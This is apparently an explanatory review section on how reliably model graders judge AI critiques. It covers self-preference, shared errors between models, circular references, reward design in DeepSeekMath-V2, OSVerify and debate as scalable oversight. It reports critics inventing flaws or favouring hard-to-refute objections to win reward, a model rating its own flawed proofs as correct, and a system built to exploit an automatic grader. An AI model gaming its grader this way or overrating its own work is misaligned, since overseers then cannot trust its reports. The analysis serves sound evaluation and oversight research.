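Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without saying who wrote either. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders, because the models often changed their preference when the order was switched (GPT-4 in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%).

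GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models also preferred their own summaries. The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but the models' preferences couldn't all be right. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, the two probabilities would add up to 1.3. They would add up to 1 if the two models agreed about quality. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

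Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles, after which the models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. To test whether recognition causes the preference, the team labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary had their own name on it, but on the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference. The team says its results don't prove causation.

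A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) checked this with questions that have known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions that the model had itself answered badly.

That pattern suggests another explanation. A model that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two counts as self-preference.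 These are some of their results for general instructions (the middle column follows from the other two):

| Judge | Probability given to its own inferior answer | Probability given to another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

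The smallest judge chose more or less at random. The larger judges chose their own inferior answers less often, but a larger share of the errors they did make was specific to their own answers. This may be real self-preference, or a strong model's losing answers may be less bad than those of other models, since the team matched answers only on whether they had lost. For these instructions, a majority of three other models decided which answer was worse, so the control itself depends on model judgments.

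Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies in this way, including the one on summaries, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty, but their abstract applies the same figure to the results that survived, so the individual results are safer to use. They found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias, whereas *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning does.

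This control shows whether judges favour themselves, but the errors it subtracts still matter to someone who wants to know whether a critique is right. Qwen2.5-7B gave a probability of about a third to inferior answers by other models. Even if a model has no preference for its own text, its grades of its own critiques are likely to be least reliable on the problems that led it to make false criticisms.

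### Grading what the grader can't solve

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a grader's own ability affects its grading. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human judgments of whether it was correct. Five of the models then graded pairs of responses, choosing the correct one in each pair. The table shows three graders' agreement with the human judgments (kappa) on questions they had answered correctly themselves and on questions they had not.

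| Grader | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o graded fairly well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. An overall average would hide this difference, particularly if most of the questions were easy for the grader.

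Questions a model gets wrong are also harder, which could explain part of the drop. But the human-written reference restored most of the agreement, so the graders seem to have lacked the right answer rather than the ability to compare responses with it. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, since the human annotators used the same references.

The graders also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. This held with every kind of reference, though human-written references narrowed the gap. Self-preference could explain the gap, but so could a model repeating the mistake that led to its wrong answer.

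### When a model writes the reference

A reference answer helps a grader only if it is correct. The 40 questions from the older benchmark came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. A grader that relies on one of these flawed answers will penalise a critic that is right where GPT-4 was wrong, and reward one that repeats GPT-4's mistake.

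Soboroff (2025) makes the same objection about search engines in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*: when a model writes the standard, no system can be measured as better than that model. As with wrong step labels, a critic that repeats the mistakes in the references outscores a perfect one, so improving on the model that wrote the references looks like a decline. *CriticEval* and MetaCritique both have this risk because GPT-4 models wrote or drafted their references.

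But experts don't have to write every reference themselves. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' agreement with the human judgments was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. Checking an answer is usually quicker than writing one, although a checked reference critique can still be incomplete.

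### Different models with the same mistakes

The obvious response is to use one model as the critic and another as the grader. This helps less if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose that two models each judge 100 criticisms and each gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they will have the same outcome on 68. If they are in fact both wrong on 12, they are both right on 72 and have the same outcome on 84. Error consistency measures this overlap, with the same correction for chance as kappa:

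k = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5

In this example, when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models' mistakes were, then had nine judges mark the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer.

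Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge put the two in the wrong order. Across all the models, similarity and marks had an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still significant for all nine judges.

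They also compared 130 models at five levels of accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for chance. If this trend has continued, choosing a grader from a different developer now protects less against shared errors than it used to, and a panel of graders provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. But the models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the data are correlations on multiple-choice questions. Nobody changed how similar the models were to test whether the grades would change too.

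Grades of critiques show some sign of the same problem. When judging whether a criticism was significant, the three model graders tested for PeerReview Bench agreed with each other far more often than with either scientist. The graders may have made the same errors, or they may just have applied a common standard that differs from the scientists'.

### Labels that a model helped to make

Comparing grades with expert labels would expose a grader that shares the critic's errors, unless the grader has influenced the labels. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people saw a system's assessment and then confirmed or changed it. They usually agreed blindly, even when the system was wrong, which the article calls the rubber-stamp effect.

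The effect can make a grader that does no better than chance look respectable. Of the 100 criticisms in the first example, the grader with shared misconceptions judges 62 correctly (56 valid ones accepted and 6 invalid ones rejected), and its kappa is 0. Now suppose the experts see its grades first and leave half of its 38 mistakes uncorrected. Their labels will match its grades on 62 + 19 = 81 criticisms, and kappa will be about 0.46. Retraining the grader on these labels would teach it some of its own mistakes.

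Experts should therefore record their own judgments before they see the grader's. This prevents the grader's judgments from directly influencing theirs, but it doesn't address the influence of anything else a model has supplied. In the test of MetaCritique, for instance, GPT-4 supplied both the claims and the reference critique.

### The argument from information retrieval

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced circularity early, because a search engine and its grader both predict whether a passage is relevant. At TREC 2024, part of a series of shared tests for search systems, 75 systems ranked passages for the same queries. A language-model tool called UMBRELA graded the passages, and people graded them for some of the queries. The systems ranked similarly under both sets of grades (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), and another research team concluded that the tool could replace people.

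Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute this. They point out that very weak systems are easy to rank and raise the overall correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the tool and the human graders disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in four. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the humans had graded only 27 queries.

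A system can also exploit UMBRELA. Clarke's team entered one that collected passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them, and ordered them mainly by those judgments. The system ranked 5th under UMBRELA's assessments and 28th under human assessments.

The more worrying case involves honest developers. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. By human judgment, this improved the systems, so developers would have good reason to do it. But UMBRELA then became much worse at ranking the systems. Among the top 60, tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people's. The simulation is an extreme case, because it used the same grades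 to reorder the passages and to score them.

The same thing can happen to critics. Suppose one critic makes 70 valid criticisms in 100 and another makes 50, and both discard whatever the grader with unrelated mistakes rejects. The first keeps 56 valid criticisms and 6 invalid ones, which raises its valid share from 70% to 90%. The second keeps 40 and 10, which raises its share from 50% to 80%. But if the same grader now scores what is left and repeats its earlier decisions, it will give both critics 100%. Filtering with the grader improved both critics' output, but the grader can no longer measure the difference between them.

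Dietz concludes in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a successful test of a grader holds only for the systems that existed at the time, because later ones are more likely to have a similar grader built in. Running several graders or varying the prompts doesn't solve this, since developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz wants fresh human judgments in every round of evaluation, and human-written standards that a model couldn't have guessed from the task alone, though she admits such standards are getting harder to write.

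### Is model grading circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, make the stronger claim that in many systems, using one model to confirm another's statement is circular by construction, and a better model wouldn't help. They distinguish three kinds of software tool by what its output can justify. An observer reports something about the world, such as a database entry. A computation derives something from observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces a statement that may or may not be true. They argue that many systems treat all three outputs as observations. When one model confirms another's statement, such a system records the statement as supported, although nobody has observed or calculated anything new.

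In the average-speed example, critique C claims that 30 + 60 is 80. A second model's agreement adds no new observation, whereas a calculator shows that the sum is 90. The paper contains no experiments, and its theorem applies only to systems that don't distinguish between the three kinds of tool.

This argument goes too far if it is meant to rule out all model grading. When the grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the critic's accepts a criticism, the probability that the criticism is valid rises from 70% to 90%. A rejection lowers it to 37%. These verdicts are evidence in the ordinary sense, even though the grader only produces statements. A human expert's verdict is also often a judgment rather than an observation, and people rely on it because experts have been right before. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the track record then provides the justification, not the verdict itself.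 That is a fair point, because without some outside check nobody could tell the informative grader from the one whose grades are worthless. Model grading therefore depends on such checks, but it is not circular in every case.

### Other information and other model families

Defenders of model grading can also reply that the grader often has an easier task than the critic. With a correct reference, the grader mainly compares two texts, and if it can run code, it may be able to test the critic's objection. The same model can then do both jobs without merely repeating its first judgment, as GPT-4o's results with human-written references suggest. This argument is much weaker if the grader sees only what the critic saw.

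Choosing a grader from another model family is an easier remedy, and it should remove any preference for the grader's own text. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes questions and answers that a good research report should cover. The researchers tested it for circularity with a system designed to exploit this kind of evaluation. They credit the combination of basing the questions on source documents and using a different model family (Claude and Llama) with protecting the scores, so it isn't clear how much the change of family achieved. The results on similar mistakes suggest that a change of family is not enough by itself.

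An evaluator can test for shared errors before relying on a new grader. Experts label a sample of criticisms from several critics without seeing any grades, and the evaluator compares how often the grader accepts each critic's false criticisms. If it accepts 6 of 30 from one critic and 24 of 30 from another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The grader may share the second critic's misconceptions or just be more likely to accept claims written in its style, but in either case the evaluator can't use its scores to compare the two critics fairly.

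## Grading a critic with a grader that is no stronger

Expert labels can expose a biased grader only when experts can tell which criticisms are false. When few people can follow a proof or program, evaluators have to use a model as the grader, and their strongest model may be the critic itself. If judging a critique takes the same skill as writing one, the grader will be wrong about as often as the critic. Its grades then need to be checked by another grader, whose grades also need checking, and so on without end.

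This regress would stop if checking each judgment were easier than making it. Most methods for training critics on model grades assume it is, because checking a reported flaw seems easier than finding one.

### Flaws that are easy or hard to check

How much easier it is to check a criticism than to find it depends on the criticism. Suppose a proof claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and a critic objects that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The critic may have tried dozens of numbers, but the grader needs only a few multiplications. Similarly, if a critic objects that a cited theorem applies only to continuous functions, the grader can look the theorem up.

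Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give an example from *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of olympiad solutions with expert step labels. One solution concerned a rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It claimed that every cut must then run all the way across, and the experts had accepted this. The claim fails for a square divided into a top and a bottom half, with only the bottom half then cut vertically in two. The vertical cut stops at the first cut, at a point that is a corner of only two rectangles. The team relabelled as invalid five of the 42 solutions that the experts had passed, including this one.

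The drawing shows only that the claim is false. To conclude that the proof fails, the grader also has to see that later steps depend on the claim and that no small repair would save them.

The objection "this step does not follow" is much harder to check, because it gives the grader nothing to calculate or look up. The grader has to either refute it by finding an argument for the step or be satisfied that there is none. Suppose step 9 of a proof divides by x − 1 and the critic objects that x could be 1. If step 2 has shown that x is greater than 3, the objection fails, but a grader that reads only step 9 will accept it. In the worst case, the grader has to work through the whole proof, as the critic did.

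### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging gets easier from one level of critique to the next. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of these answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. Still others read two of the critiques as well as the answers before giving their own answer.

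Someone at the last level benefits from five pieces of work, including their own, so a fair comparison is a majority vote that uses the same total effort, such as a vote among five direct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Answering directly | After reading two answers | After also reading two critiques | Best vote for the same effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
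| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and in four of the five sets people were faster at judging critiques than at judging answers. But the advantage over voting was at most one question out of 64 in four sets, and two or three questions in mathematics. The study also measured whether people got the exam question right, not whether they could tell which criticisms were valid.

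People could also improve somewhat on a model that outperformed them. On harder mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time and people 43.8%. People who read two of the model's answers got 68.8% right, and those who also read its critiques got 70.3%. With a further level of model-written critique, accuracy fell to 65.6%. The extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and exam, though it had helped when people wrote all the critiques. The differences are between one and five questions, so they are weak evidence about whether the task keeps getting easier.

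The models themselves gained little from judging critiques. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, it was right 55.5% of the time after reading one right and one wrong answer, hardly better than picking one at random. After reading two wrong answers, it was right 1.1% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but the second result points to a general danger that a grader may consider only what it is given to judge.

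### Why checking helps precision more than recall

Suppose a proof has four flaws and a critic correctly reports one. A grader can check the report and find that its precision is 1. Its recall is only 0.25, but to know this the grader would have to find the other three flaws, which was the critic's job. Checking reported flaws takes more effort as the critique gets longer, whereas the effort of noticing omissions depends on how long and difficult the work being critiqued is.

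To judge recall, a grader therefore has to write its own critique, in effect. Rahman and colleagues instructed a model to re-examine a critic's judgment of each step, looking for errors the critic had missed and correct steps it had marked wrong. But a model that could reliably find the missed errors could have replaced the critic.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards a critic

Shao and colleagues put the idea that checking is easier into practice with DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025. They collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from mathematics contests, and had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Experts marked a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a severe gap. A critic then learned to list each proof's flaws and give a mark. If the expert's mark was s and the critic's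 was s′, the reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided the critic followed the required format. This reward left the critic free to invent flaws.

To prevent this, experts also rated the critic's reports. A report got 0 if all the flaws it described were unfounded and 0.5 if only some were. If all were real, it got 1, or 0.5 if it contained misleading wording or a mark that didn't fit the flaws. The team trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied its rating, R_meta, into the critic's reward:

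R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The following table applies this formula to a proof with three fatal errors, which an expert would mark 0. It assumes that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and that the critic follows the format.

| The critic's report | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 0, one of the fatal errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark 0, all three fatal errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark 0, all three fatal errors and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
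| Mark 0, only an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark 0.5, only a real but minor slip | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mark 1, no errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The critic no longer gains anything from a report of only invented flaws. But the last row shows that the meta-verifier doesn't measure recall. Its instructions are to accept a report of no flaws "even if there are obvious errors". The critic loses its reward for such a report only because an expert has graded the proof.

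The expert's mark in turn gives a critic an incentive to find one decisive error rather than all of them. Once a critic has identified a fatal error with certainty, another criticism can't raise its reward and may lower it. If the meta-verifier would accept the extra criticism 80% of the time, adding it reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0.9. This incentive is reasonable for deciding whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician who wants to repair the proof would prefer the full list.

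### What the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 measures

With the new reward, the average rating of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation. Because the meta-verifier gave these ratings, the rise has at least three possible explanations: the critic may have stopped inventing flaws, learned which invented flaws the meta-verifier accepts, or begun reporting fewer flaws.

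Reports without flaws also affect the average, since they normally get a 1. If 40% of the reports had no flaws both before and after, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.75 to about 0.93. If that share had grown instead, the average could have risen without any improvement in the criticisms. Expert ratings of a sample of reports from before and after the change would separate these explanations.

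Some independent evidence suggests that the system as a whole works. Experts checked its highest-scoring proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for the solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and where it failed, it usually identified real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that its verdicts are accurate, at least on these contests, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

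Kong and colleagues avoided part of the problem by giving the grader information that the critic lacked. They trained a critic on about 2,000 expert annotations. The grader that supplied its reward, gpt-oss-120b, is a poor critic of proofs, but it could read the expert's analysis of each one. The trained critic reached an F1 of 82.1 on separate test proofs and beat GPT-5.5. That score covers only the critic's verdicts, but it shows that a grader can help train a critic more capable than itself if an expert has already analyzed the proofs.

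### Votes in place of human labels

Shao and colleagues wanted to do without the expert as well, since new proofs became harder to mark as the model improved. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the experts' marks with an automatic procedure:

1. The critic writes many independent reports on the same proof.
2. For each report of a flaw, the meta-verifier gives several judgments, and the report counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
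3. The proof gets the lowest mark that any report gave it, if enough reports with that mark are valid.
4. If no report contains a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or asks an expert.

Repetition improves recall. If a critic has a 10% chance of noticing a fatal error each time it reads a proof, it has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.9⁶⁴) of noticing the error at least once in 64 readings. Repetition also produces more false alarms. If the critic has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw each time it reads a sound proof, it has a 96% chance of inventing at least one in 64 readings. The meta-verifier's votes are supposed to remove these false alarms.

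Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. If the critic never notices a certain kind of error, further readings won't help, and the proof will enter the training data with a mark of 1. Voting similarly makes the grader more consistent but strengthens its systematic mistakes. A majority of nine votes raises accuracy from 70% to 90% on a criticism the grader usually judges correctly, but lowers it from 30% to 10% on one it usually misjudges.

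The procedure also brings the critic and its grader closer together, because one model trained on both kinds of data could write reports and judge them. If the same model did both during labelling, its votes could confirm mistakes it had made as a critic, which would be the most direct form of the shared-error problem. Shao and colleagues report that checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no sample size or rate of agreement. Those details matter because experts were the only outside check on these labels.

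A model may also criticise its own work. The team found that a model which wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore trained it with a reward of 0.76 for the proof's quality and 0.24 for an honest assessment. If the proof is worthless, the model can still earn 0.24 by accurately reporting why it fails, but it earns nothing by calling the proof perfect.

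### Image regions in place of explanations

Another way to end the regress is to make the critic's reasons checkable by a program. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, did this for critics that judge whether an image matches its description. Their critic gives a verdict and, if the image is wrong, draws a box around the fault. The reward is the overlap between this box and one supplied with the training data:

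overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

If both boxes are 10 units square and the critic's is 5 units too far to the right, they share 50 of the 150 square units they cover together, so the reward is 0.33. For comparison, the team trained other critics to explain the fault in words and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge whether each explanation meant the same as a reference.

| Critic and training | Score on the test of image verdicts | Minutes per training step |
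|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B, before training | 0.650 | |
| With boxes | 0.661 | 8.1 |
| With explanations | 0.662 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.654 | |
| With boxes | 0.671 | 8.7 |
| With explanations | 0.670 | 11.1 |

Boxes and explanations scored practically the same, although Zhang and colleagues say that boxes "beat" explanations. The clear advantage of boxes is that training steps took about a fifth less time. Zhang and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that a fixed rule prevents the critic from exploiting a model grader. But the critics trained on explanations did just as well, so the experiment gives no sign that they had exploited their model grader.

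Like a step label, a box shows where the fault is but not what it is, so a critic that boxes the correct hand but says its colour is wrong gets full credit even when the real fault is a sixth finger. Missing objects are even harder to handle, because there may be no obvious place to draw the box. The program also still relies on the judgment of whoever supplied the correct boxes.

Zhang and colleagues also questioned whether to multiply the rewards for verdict and reasons, as Shao and colleagues do. With multiplication, a critic that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing about where the fault was. If it is right on 60% of the flawed images, it learns nothing about the fault's location from the other 40%. They therefore used the flawed images twice, once to train the verdict and once to train only the box. This raised the two critics' scores from 0.661 to 0.668 and from 0.671 to 0.680. The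 gains are small, and separate rewards lose some of multiplication's protection, because the critic can again earn the full reward for a verdict whose reasons are wrong.

### Proposing errors and validating them separately

OSVerify, the system Nie and colleagues describe in their October 2026 paper, gives the two jobs to separate components. It is meant for situations where models produce far more proofs than experts can read and few are valid. The system should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting hardly any valid ones.

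A proposer searches for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. It always has the full text available, since a passage can look wrong out of context. A validator then receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is substantial, minor or not real. The validator judges each error 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if any error gets enough votes for "substantial".

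The team compared this with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof. The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs rejected when each method may reject at most 5% of the valid ones. The last column shows the effect of training the validator.

| Model | Proofs | Vote on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
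| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | First Proof (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini | Putnam competition | 58.1 | 82.9 | |
| gpt-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 82.9 | 85.7 | |
| gpt-5-mini | First Proof (research problems) | 42.6 | 60.0 | |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid proofs left for experts by 46% on average, or 57% with the trained validator. The effect on an expert's workload depends on how rare valid proofs are. If a share p of the proofs is valid, and the system rejects a share t of the invalid and f of the valid ones, the number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one is

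1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f))

If p is 10% and f is 5%, the Putnam results imply 6.8 proofs with voting, 3.8 with OSVerify and 2.0 with the trained validator.

These results are slightly optimistic because the team chose the thresholds on the test proofs. The sets are also small: Hard2Verify has only 37 valid proofs after the relabelling, so a 5% limit allows one wrong rejection. But the main result held up on the Putnam problems when the team set the threshold with 100 other valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting could not reject any proof at the same limit.

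The experiments also test directly whether checking an error is easier than judging a proof. Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored a randomly chosen invalid proof higher than a valid one 68% of the time, and a substantial error higher than a minor or invented one 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The results support the argument, but the comparison isn't quite fair. People labelled the proofs, whereas GPT-6 Astra labelled the errors, so the 90% measures agreement with a stronger model. Some invented errors may also be easy to dismiss, which would raise the figure without making the difficult errors easier to judge.

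A validator can only confirm errors that the proposer has found, which limits recall. On Hard2Verify, training the validator brought no improvement because it was already confirming nearly everything useful that the proposer had found. In most of the remaining invalid proofs, the proposer had presumably missed the decisive error. Searching smaller pieces helped, but most of the gain came from the first two rounds of splitting.

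The validator's training data partly avoids the regress. Valid proofs contain no substantial errors, so the team could label every error the proposer reported in them as not substantial, without judging it. For invalid proofs, they gave the untrained validator a reference solution and kept an error only if the validator judged it substantial in at least three of five attempts. Without this check, the trained system rejected 84.8% of the invalid Putnam proofs instead of 89.6%.

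Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints in mathematics. They report that OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 and that experts confirmed them, though the main results survived correction. This shows that the approach can find real flaws in research that few people can check, but a count of confirmed mistakes gives neither precision nor recall.

### What a critic can learn from a fixed grader

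Nie and colleagues trained only the validator, so their proposer couldn't adapt to its weaknesses, but a critic trained on a grader's scores can adapt to the grader's. Suppose the critic correctly classifies a proof as probably wrong but can't find the error. It could report a calculation error that doesn't exist, which the grader would accept 5% of the time, or object that a central step lacks justification, which the grader would accept 50% of the time because the objection is hard to refute. The second option earns ten times the reward on average, so training will favour it. The critic's score then rises although it hasn't found any more errors.

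A critic could learn other habits in the same way. It might write in technical language, if the grader accepts technical claims too readily, or repeat misconceptions that the grader shares. It might also make only one or two safe criticisms. Wen and colleagues note more generally that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the model it trains improves. None of these studies measured how far critics exploit a fixed grader, so the concern rests on reasoning about how training works.

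Retraining the grader on the critic's latest reports should help, provided the new labels don't come from the grader itself. If experts rate a fresh sample of reports in each round, they can catch a new kind of invention before the critic relies on it too much. If the grader labels the new reports, it will probably accept the same inventions it accepted before. Shao and colleagues retrained their critic in every round, but the last two rounds used automatic labels, so new weaknesses could have gone unnoticed.

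### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak grader may do better if a second model argues against the critic. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models or people defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In a debate over critique B of the average-speed solution, the opponent would reply that a car travelling at 30 km/h covers 15 km in half an hour, not 60. The judge can check this by multiplying 30 by 0.5, without having to solve the problem.

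Debate can also make a vague objection easier to check. If the critic says that step 9 does not follow, the opponent has to supply the missing argument, and the critic then has to say which line of it is wrong. Ideally, they narrow their disagreement to one line that the judge can check. A critic that relies on objections too laborious for the judge to refute would lose this exchange, because the opponent does the work of refuting them.

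The evidence for debate is mixed. According to Wen and colleagues, early experiments with models and people gave promising results on one set of reading questions, but a later study of more varied reasoning tasks found limited benefits. They prefer critiques of critiques partly because the judge can then reject both sides, whereas debate assumes that one side wins. Nie and colleagues tried a related method in which copies of a model discuss a proof before giving a verdict. At the 5% limit, a vote over such discussions rejected 78.8% of the invalid proofs in Hard2Verify. When the validator checked each error the discussions raised, the figure was 84.6%.

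Debate also depends on the debaters' abilities. If the opponent can't find the argument that justifies step 9, the judge may accept a false criticism. A more persuasive debater may also win with a worse case. Giving the opponent an incentive to find flaws the critic missed could improve recall, but the judge won't hear about flaws that neither debater notices.

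## Correcting model grades with a small set of expert labels

An evaluator who only wants to know what share of a critic's criticisms are valid can accept some wrong grades, as long as they know how far the grader's errors distort the estimate. A modest number of expert labels can show the size of that distortion.

### Undoing known error rates

Take the grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the critic's. It accepts 80% of valid criticisms and 20% of invalid ones, and it reported 62% for a critic whose true share was 70%. If v is the true share of valid criticisms, t the true-acceptance rate and f the false-acceptance rate, the observed share is

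o = v × t + (1 − v) × f

and solving for v gives

v = (o − f)/(t − f)

The corrected rate here is (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42/0.6 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders.

The formula fails when the two rates are equal, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explicitly excludes. For a grader that accepts 80% of both valid and invalid criticisms, it gives 0/0. When the rates are close, small errors in the observed share become large errors in the corrected share. Suppose the rates are 0.8 and 0.7, and 70% of a critic's criticisms are valid. The expected observed share is 77%, but if chance makes it 79%, the corrected share rises from 70% to 90%. The same two-point error would move the first grader's corrected share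 by only about three points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) therefore recommends reporting the difference t − f, which statisticians call Youden's J, alongside any corrected score.

The grader's error rates have to come from expert labels, which adds uncertainty. Suppose experts label 100 criticisms and find 70 valid and 30 invalid. Even with unlimited model grades, the corrected share of valid criticisms has a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of about 6.7 percentage points. If the 100 criticisms were a random sample of the critic's own work, counting the valid ones would give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the formula is a poor use of labels from the critic under test. Its advantage is that an evaluator could measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for other critics, though this is risky.

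### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, that corrects the average directly. It has three steps:

1. Average the model's grades over a large number of unlabelled criticisms.
2. Have experts label a random sample of the same critic's criticisms, and subtract the experts' average from the grader's average on that sample. The result is the grader's average error.
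3. Subtract this error from the average in step 1.

Suppose the grader accepts 62% of 2,000 unlabelled criticisms, and experts label another 100:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say valid | 54 | 14 |
| Experts say invalid | 7 | 25 |

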